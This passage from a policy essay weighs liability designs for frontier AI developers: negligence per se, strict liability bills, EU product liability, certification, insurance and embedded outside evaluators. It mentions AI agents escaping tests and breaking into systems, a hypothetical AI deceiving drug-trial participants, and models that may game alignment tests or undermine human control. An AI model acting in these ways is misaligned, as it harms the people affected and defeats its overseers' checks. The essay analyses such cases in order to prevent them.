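| Chance that a proper safeguard would have prevented the harm | Award for loss of chance | All-or-nothing award |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €2 million | €0 |
| 40% | €4 million | €0 |
| 60% | €6 million | €10 million |

If the developer kept its records and the old model, the hospital has an advantage over the workers in Turkey, who could not rerun the events of spring 2018. But any estimate of what the criminal could have done with other tools would be mostly guesswork. It would also let careless developers use each other's carelessness as a defense. If every company's model would have helped the criminal, each could say that its own safeguard would have changed nothing.

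TotalEnergies similarly argued that the cuts the claimants wanted would not reduce the climate risk. The claimants replied that the company had to do its part whatever the effect worldwide. The judges agreed that a company must act on risks it contributes to, but they were deciding what belongs in a plan. To win damages, the hospital has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented this attack, or at least had a real chance of doing so.

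### How an American hospital could use a breach of SB 53

A hospital in California could sue for negligence without a due diligence law. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a criminal builds a destructive computer worm using a model that a company released without properly checking how people might misuse it. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

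A breach of a safety statute could make the claim easier through a doctrine called *negligence per se*, under which the court presumes that someone who broke a safety law was careless. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669* gives California's conditions:

1. the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
2. the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
3. the law was designed to prevent that kind of event;
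4. the victim belongs to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides whether the defendant broke the law and caused the harm, and the judge decides whether the law was meant for such a case, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction. The instruction also cites a 2016 ruling that could help the hospital with causation. Under that ruling, once a claimant shows a violation and a substantial probability that it caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the violation did not cause the injury.

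SB 53 gives people harmed by a model no private right of action, so the developer would argue that lawmakers meant to keep victims from enforcing the act. That argument shouldn't be decisive in California, because SB 53 preserves existing remedies and the hospital would be suing for negligence, using the breach of the act only as evidence.

But the presumption replaces only the proof of carelessness. The Judicial Council says negligence per se is not a separate claim, so the hospital would still need a duty of care that the courts or the legislature had recognised. The claimants in the California Court of Appeal's *California Service Station etc. Assn. v. American Home Assurance Co* (1998) took a broader view, arguing that meeting the four conditions was enough to establish liability.

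In other states, the lack of a right to sue matters more. South Carolina's Supreme Court considered a claim against an insurer that had allegedly breached a statutory duty to report. The claimant could not use the breach to prove negligence, because the insurer owed him no duty under ordinary law and the statute gave him no right to sue. A hospital suing an AI developer there would first have to persuade the judge that developers owe a duty of care to people their customers attack.

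SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk may be a bigger obstacle than its lack of a right to sue. The definition includes expert help with weapons of mass destruction but not with hacking, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and risks mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Here a human directed the attack, and the harm was about a hundredth of that sum. A judge could easily decide that the act was not designed to prevent this kind of event. The hospital could reply that lawmakers named AI-enabled hacking among the dangers in the act's opening findings. Its case would be stronger if the criminal had given one instruction and left the model to work alone.

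The hospital would also have to choose a violation it could link to the harm. The developer's failure to publish a report would be easy to prove, but publishing it would be unlikely to have stopped the criminal. Failure to run a promised safety test would be a better basis, because the test might have led to a safeguard.

Under a statute on the French model, a duty to take reasonable vigilance measures would add little to an American negligence claim. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) advises lawyers to look for statutes with concrete requirements, because a claim that depends on whether conduct was "reasonable" is likely to become an ordinary negligence claim. A specific duty to map and rank risks might add more.

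### Harms that no claim can repair

A large developer could afford to pay €10 million in damages. But if an attack on hospitals across a continent caused €200 billion of harm and the developer had €20 billion, the victims would recover at most 10% of their losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability when it looks "enormous" or "indeterminate".

The United States accepted such a limit for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues say this helps victims get paid quickly, but point out that a cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do.

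Compensation also cannot help the dead. Their families can sue if they survive and the courts still work, but a disaster that destroyed both would lead to no lawsuits. A reader commenting on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that a company would be sued for negligently killing one person but not for killing a million. That is too cynical, since a disaster on that scale could still leave survivors and working courts.

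Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If ten million people each lost €20, the total would be €200 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover €20. Election interference might injure no identifiable person. The French law can help a little because organisations can claim too. In the Yves Rocher case, €30,000 of the €40,000 that Petrol-İş received was for harm to the collective interests of the workers it represents, though such a sum would be trivial compared with damage to a whole society.

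Another response, discussed under the same LessWrong post, is to award punitive damages in smaller cases, such as the hospital's, to reflect the uninsurable disaster the developer risked. The person defending the proposal there accepts that companies might then work hard to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings but do little about the disaster itself. A French court could not award punitive damages under the vigilance law, which only requires a company to repair the harm that compliance would have avoided. For harm that nobody could repair, claimants would have to seek an injunction before it happened.

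## Would this kind of liability deter unsafe development better than the alternatives?

A due diligence law would probably deter unsafe AI development better than ordinary negligence law, because it gives outsiders information and lets them go to court before anyone is hurt. Strict liability should deter better still for harms that a developer can afford to pay for, because the developer pays even when it took reasonable care. Neither is enough to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. These conclusions rest mainly on theory. No study has isolated the effect of civil liability under France's due diligence law, and no country seems to have made frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

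### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's models have a 3% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and that a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $25 million of harm a year (2.5% of $1 billion), so society would gain from it. The developer would gain only if it would otherwise have to pay for most of that harm.

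| What the developer expects to pay | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $25 million | Yes |
| A fifth of the harm, because one claim in five succeeds | $5 million | No |
| Only a $1 million penalty, the most SB 53 allows for a violation | At most $1 million | No |

The safeguard would be worth buying only if the developer expected to pay for at least 80% of the harm. Payouts for AI harms could easily fall below that, since some victims will never learn that a model was involved and others will settle for little or fail to prove causation.

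The calculation leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as reputation and the consciences of the staff. It also assumes that the developer knows its chance of causing a disaster. No developer can estimate that chance reliably, but a duty to map risks would at least make it try.

### Negligence misses the decision to build

Negligence law already applies to AI developers, and in theory it would be enough here. One definition of negligence, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is disputed, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The burden here is $20 million and the expected harm avoided is $25 million, so a court with these figures would find the developer negligent for skipping the safeguard. The developer would then face $30 million a year in expected liability (3% of $1 billion), all of which it could avoid by spending $20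 million.

Courts rarely have such figures, and they ask narrower questions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil compares AI developers with a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a big car. Weil expects judges to treat AI the same way, by checking only whether a developer did the standard tests. If that is right, negligence law overlooks the most important decision, which is whether to train or release the model at all.

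The case for negligence is that it adapts. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a court can judge each accident on its facts, whereas a regulator has to update its rules before the harm occurs. They also think many courts would be harder for companies to capture than one agency. But new case law may take years or decades to develop, and most claims settle before a judge rules. They conclude that lawsuits should supplement safety regulation, not replace it.

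A due diligence law uses the same standard of reasonable care, so it shares many of these weaknesses. Its advantage is that the developer must look for and record hazards, which should raise the share of claims that succeed. A French-style duty could also cover the decision to release a model, if the plan had identified a grave risk that no available safeguard addressed. No court has yet applied the French law this way.

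### Strict liability reaches safeguards nobody has invented

With the $20 million safeguard, the developer's models would still cause an average of $5 million of harm a year (0.5% of $1 billion). The victims would bear that loss under negligence or a due diligence law, because the developer took reasonable care, but the developer would pay for it under strict liability.

The liability rule also affects which safeguards a developer has reason to invent. Suppose it could spend $2 million a year on research that would halve the remaining risk and so prevent $2.5 million of harm. The research would pay for itself under strict liability, but probably not under a negligence rule, because a court is unlikely to fault a company for lacking a safeguard that no one has developed.

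Weil (2024) made this argument against SB 1047, the California bill that would have tied liability to a developer's safety measures. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, a commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished, Weil wrote that developers should be asking how to make their systems safe, not just "what boxes they have to check". Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a company could follow every known best practice and still cause a disaster. The state would then struggle to prove that the company's plan was inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one.

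That criticism also applies to the French model, but with less force, because Paris judges can go beyond checking formal compliance and ask whether a plan's measures suit the risks it lists. But they can only compare those measures with something a careful company could have done.

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The usual test is whether the activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training the largest models meets it. Porcaro (2026), another law professor, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means. He concedes that the doctrine covers injuries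 and property damage, not stolen data or lost money. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to add to the list of dangerous activities, and usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once the defendant has sold it. Strict liability for AI would therefore probably need a statute.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that reaches any of these levels:

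- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill counts deaths, injuries and damage over twelve months as well as in a single event, so 100 deaths in 100 separate conversations with one developer's chatbots would qualify, though they would not under SB 53. Victims could sue on their own or as a class. Each developer that contributed to a model could be required to pay the full amount and then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Companies and people who only use a model would be exempt from claims under the act, and the developer could not pass the cost on to them by contract.

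The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". Strict liability would partly solve this problem because victims would no longer have to show what a careful developer would have done, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

The thresholds are a weakness because a developer would owe nothing under the bill for 99 deaths but could owe compensation for all 100 if one more person died. The hospital in the earlier example would have a claim only if a court treated its shutdown as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

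Strict liability has gained support since AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, and that it could discourage developers from publishing their models' weights or push them into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to enter their markets and do the work itself.

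The most common objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so any model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable. This holds only if developers collect most of the benefits they create. If a model helps researchers cure a disease, much of the gain goes to patients, while the developer gets a subscription fee. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit could drop some projects that would benefit society. That loss is probably acceptable for harms on the scale of the institute's thresholds, but the objection is stronger against strict liability for every small mistake a chatbot makes.

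### Europe will treat AI as a product

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). Member states must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026. From then on, software, including AI, counts as a product, and its maker is liable for harm from a defect even if the maker was not careless. The maker can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Some countries will be late. On 4 December, Austria's government had still not put its bill to parliament.

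The claimant still has to show a defect, which broadly means that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, but claimants under France's vigilance law have no such presumption.

The directive has two gaps that matter for frontier AI. It compensates individuals, not companies, and excludes purely financial losses, a limit that ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. The hospital's patients could claim for their injuries, but the hospital could not claim for its repair bills. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it might not cover an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face. A vigilance plan, by contrast, has to cover the company's own activities, whether or not it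 has released anything.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. According to Kierans and colleagues, claimants could have obtained documents about high-risk AI systems, and if a company refused a disclosure order, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

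Some members of the European Parliament now want it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI with an exploding phone charger and called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act gives victims no right to damages, so it does not fill the gap van Sparrentak described.

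American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, would change this for frontier models. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well people could control it, how the developer had tested it before release, and whether the developer had documented, assessed and reduced foreseeable risks. Developers would have to keep the relevant records for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

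Those factors closely resemble the contents of a vigilance plan. In practice, product liability for AI may become an argument about whether the developer exercised due diligence, but only after someone is hurt. The idea of a "defect" is also awkward to apply to a general-purpose model that did what a criminal asked. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict and product liability fit best when an AI system works as a limited tool and the tool itself fails. They fit less well when the harm results from a long task that a person and an AI agent carried out together.

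### Certification would trade lawsuits for oversight

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits are the wrong way to deal with customers who misuse AI. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone. A power company pays if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a burglar uses an electric drill. Because people use intelligence in almost everything they do, he doubts that courts could ever decide which misuses of artificial intelligence were unforeseeable. He adds that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

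In place of these lawsuits, he proposes voluntary certification:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that set safety standards.
2. A developer chooses one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer is immune from injury claims over its customers' misuse, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If a body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its immunity.

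The last step is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since they would share the consequences of its failures. It may not work if that body certifies most of the industry, because the commission would hesitate to expose every major developer to lawsuits at once.

In the $20 million example, immunity would remove nearly all the legal savings from a safeguard against misuse, so the developer would install it only if the certifier's standards required it. Ball would also accept a weaker version, in which immunity covers only harms below a threshold such as $500 million. Above that threshold, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

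The comparison with electricity works better for models with published weights than for others. A power company cannot tell whether its electricity is running a burglar's drill or a carpenter's, but a developer that runs its own model can refuse a request for malicious software.

The immunity he proposes would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. He wrote in 2025 that few people would object to suing OpenAI if one of its models escaped a test and defrauded strangers. OpenAI's agents escaped a test the following year, though they broke into computer systems rather than committing fraud.

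An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered protection on much easier terms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would shield a developer from claims over disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The French law, by contrast, gives a company no immunity for publishing a plan. SB 3444 would have given developers a much stronger reason to publish a report than to buy the safeguard.

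*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that the two companies had backed opposing Illinois bills on AI catastrophes. By October, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated making companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

### Better records would help every kind of claim

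Kierans and colleagues would put less weight on new liability rules and more on records. They want developers to document their tests, safeguards and risk decisions throughout development, not just at release. An American court could consider voluntary standards such as the risk management guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, which suggests having a plan to halt development if a system's risks become unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues conclude that companies without such a plan may already be breaching their duty of care.

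They also say that good records benefit the developer, citing nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is plausible for a careful company, but a careless one would be recording evidence against itself, so it has little reason to keep thorough records voluntarily.

The paper also goes too far in suggesting that a company would be liable for any damage that follows from lacking a plan to halt development. A court would treat the standard as evidence, and the victim would still have to show that a plan would have made a difference. But records would help under every other approach, since they can show what the developer knew, which tests it ran and whether a model was involved. A due diligence law makes some of these records compulsory and public.

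### What a due diligence duty adds

The proposals differ most in what happens before an accident, and in who bears the loss when a careful developer causes one.

| Approach | Who bears the loss if reasonable care fails? | Can a court act before harm? | What do outsiders learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victim | Rarely | Little, unless they sue |
| Strict liability (model bill) | Developer, above the thresholds | Yes, if the state asks | Little, unless they sue |
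| EU product liability | Developer, if the product was defective | No | Evidence a court orders disclosed |
| Certification (Ball) | Victim, if a customer misused the model | No, but the certifier audits yearly | The standards and who meets them |
| Due diligence (French model) | Victim | Yes, if anyone with a legal interest asks | The published plan |

The French model is the only one here that lets a campaign group ask for a correction before anyone is hurt, so deterrence depends less on the size of a damages award or the chance of winning one. The published plan would also help researchers, journalists and insurers, who might never go to court.

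The main weakness of due diligence liability is that a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining $5 million of harm a year, so the developer has little financial reason to do better than the standard a court would expect. Injunctions only partly make up for this, because they are slow and leave the choice of measures to the company.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a plan for all serious harms and imposing strict liability for catastrophes. This might also make the plans more candid, because a vague plan protects a developer less if the developer has to pay for a catastrophe regardless of its plan. A candid plan could still hurt the developer in smaller cases, or when a court considers punitive damages.

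The line between the two could also depend on the type of harm rather than its size. Strict liability is easiest to justify when a model escapes from the developer's own tests, because the developer controls the experiment and the victims have no part in it. Strict liability for such escapes would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack, which may be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

### A bankrupt company can't pay

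Strict liability relies on damages to deter catastrophes, but damages are least likely to be paid in full when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its models have a small chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points, reducing expected harm by $1 billion. Because the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million. It would not buy the safeguard, even if every victim were certain to win in court.

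A high stock market value would not ensure that a company could pay damages after a catastrophe, because investors would probably sell their shares and the company's value would fall just when it owed the damages.

Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the disaster they risked. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it reveals that the system deceives people in ways its makers did not intend.

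Weil's proposal depends on how many near misses come before each disaster. If there were 1,000 for every $1 trillion catastrophe, courts could cover the full amount by charging $1 billion for each. If there were only ten, they would have to charge $100 billion for each, twice what the developer in the example could pay. He accepts that punitive damages would not deter the worst harms if near misses were rare. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. And the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional.

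Compulsory insurance would help with harms that are too large for the developer to pay for but not too large for an insurer. Weil suggests that a state agency set a minimum level of cover, which would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover the model before releasing it. The insurer would lose money if the model caused harm, so it might be more cautious than the developer's managers.

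Insurers, however, have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums. If they charged every developer the same, insurance could weaken deterrence, because a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. Ball also recalls that in the 1980s, after courts expanded liability in ways insurers could not predict, many American companies could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Published plans and independent audits would give insurers some of the information they need, which is another reason to combine liability with a due diligence duty.

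*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophes. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, it favours strict liability that falls only on the developer and is capped. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, as it did for American nuclear power. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill has no cap, but it doesn't require insurance either, so in practice the developer's assets would limit what it could pay.

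Beyond that limit, the law has to act before the harm occurs. A French-style injunction can do this, but only if claimants notice a faulty plan and a court rules in time. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

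## Which design choices would decide whether plans change safety practice?

A plan is most likely to change how a developer works if a court can find it inadequate even when the developer has fully followed it, and if outsiders can check the evidence behind it. The American state laws give courts no such power. Outside checking has advanced further. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in the autumn of 2026 to let evaluators work inside their offices, though both kept some control over what the evaluators can publish.

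### Who decides how much care is enough?

Suppose two large developers are subject to SB 53, which penalises them for departing from their own frameworks. One has promised that an outside team will test every new model for two weeks before release, and the other has promised "appropriate testing". Each releases a model after three days of tests by its own staff. Both took the same care, but only the developer that made the precise promise has clearly broken the law, so it will probably promise only "appropriate testing" in its next framework.

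OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, and the document is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. That is a sensible aim for a document the state can enforce, but it means the company's most ambitious commitments will probably be elsewhere.

Under a reasonableness test, developers gain much less from writing vague plans. The court asks what a careful developer would have done, so both developers in the example could be at fault, and the words "appropriate testing" would not protect either of them. A detailed plan then helps a careful company by giving it good evidence that it considered the danger before anything went wrong.

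Experts don't agree on what careful development looks like. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to game those tests. A judge can't settle such questions, and a developer could reasonably object if a court found it careless for omitting something that experts still dispute.

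Minimum requirements would give the judge a firmer standard than reasonableness alone. For example, a statute could require every plan to state which test results would stop a release and to report how a model behaves without its safeguards. Companies may treat a minimum as all they need to do, so the reasonableness test should apply as well. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve frameworks and found that a combination of their best practices would have scored far higher than any single framework, so lawmakers could set the minimum well above current practice without inventing new measures.

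The law could also treat breaking a promise that goes beyond the minimum as evidence of carelessness, but not as an offence in itself. Developers would then have less reason to remove such promises from their plans.

### Does publication make plans less frank?

Claimants, competitors and criminals can all read a published plan, so a company has reasons to leave things out. One recent example suggests that companies write more candidly in private. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference was small, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but someone who read only the public version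 would have been more certain than Anthropic was.

Confidential filing would let a developer explain a weakness to officials without revealing it to attackers. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already send their full frameworks to the AI Office. But nobody else can object to what confidential documents contain, and the officials may lack the expertise to judge them. Cotra adds that other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods, because the current ones are so unsettled.

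In a workable compromise, the La Poste trial judges let the company keep its detailed risk mapping confidential as long as the public version identified the risks precisely. An AI law could also bar companies from sounding more confident in the public version than in the private one, and let a judge compare the two.

A company that would rather not know about a danger can overlook it in a confidential document as easily as in a public one. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies followed formal procedures. The paper recommends recording the reasons for decisions that trade safety against other goals, which would make it harder to claim later that nobody had considered the danger.

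Protection for later repairs is easier to justify. Companies may hesitate to repair harm if, as in the Yves Rocher case, a court can use the repair against them. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this problem by barring claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, though they can use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

A rule like this would let an AI developer fix a safeguard after an attack without the fix counting as an admission of carelessness. But the developer could not then tell the court that no better safeguard was possible. The rule should not protect test results from before the attack, because the law is meant to hold developers liable when they find a danger and ignore it.

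### Who checks the plan?

France leaves checking the plans to whoever brings a lawsuit. That costs the state little and avoids the risk of officials approving a bad plan, as American regulators did with BP's. But a serious fault can go unnoticed in a document for years if nobody reads it properly, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

Compulsory audits have been hard to get through legislatures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, and that lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped lead work on the EU's Code of Practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the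 developer can't find qualified evaluators. Companies objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act.

Auditing documents or testing the finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it, because the agents in that attack ran on experimental models.

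The alternative is to put evaluators inside the company while it trains and uses its models. The evaluators can see, for example, whether monitoring covers all the company's systems and how staff respond to its alarms.

### What METR can publish about Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access". The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would review that material and share their conclusions.

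Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks, and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

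METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since August. In eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

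Earlier reviews contained fewer redactions, although METR had weaker rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But they had seen only a report that Anthropic had written. Redactions also left out little that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with four developers. Evaluators who see more secrets will probably have to withhold more, so a heavily redacted report can still come from a better investigation, though it is harder for anyone else to verify.

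Anthropic has compared the arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few people and that some of them have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, as METR itself discloses. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw their access, whereas bank examiners have legal powers.

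These are good reasons not to treat a voluntary arrangement as supervision, but a statute could deal with most of them. It could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke, pay them from a levy on developers, and let an independent official rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic aims to propose ways governments could support such evaluators by 15 December 2026.

### OpenAI's assessors have narrower access

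In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" to independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI that starts in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. It can also request redactions of confidential information. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

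Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models were behind the Hugging Face attack, so the restriction could keep some of the most important findings from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the pilot's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

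A rule like this keeps rumours out of a safety report, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from the people most likely to know what went wrong. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach its team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

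OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

Publication can also take time. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a statute should set a maximum.

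METR, Apollo and Transluce can tell the public when restrictions affected their conclusions. That right would be more useful under a due diligence law, because a claimant could point to a redaction and ask a judge to read the original in private.

### Whom can a worried employee tell?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

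Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". No court seems to have decided which account is right.

Even if Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might not have protected him. The act covers staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but METR is an outside evaluator. An employee who tells an evaluator the same thing may therefore take a much greater legal risk, even though the evaluator may understand it better than an official would.

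Developers have a legitimate reason to limit these conversations, since their staff know secrets that competitors or foreign governments would want. But if staff can raise concerns only inside the company, the people who made a decision may judge the complaint about it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists AI safety violations and retaliation among the misconduct that staff can report. It also invites reports of other problems, but for breaches of the company's own safety policies it mentions only "intentional violations", and many serious safety failures result from carelessness.

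A legislature could protect staff who report to approved evaluators, and bind those evaluators to confidentiality. Staff could then speak without asking their employer first, and its secrets would still be protected. CSIS notes that New York removed whistleblower protections from RAISE, although experts commonly regard them as cheap and highly effective.

### Who may sue, and who has to prove what?

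New York and Illinois expressly rule out private claims for breach of their AI laws. The best reason is that one attorney general can decide consistently which cases matter, whereas campaign groups may sue for publicity or ask for far more than a court can give. But France's due diligence law led to only 13 known lawsuits in roughly its first eight years. An attorney general may also lack staff or lose interest after an election.

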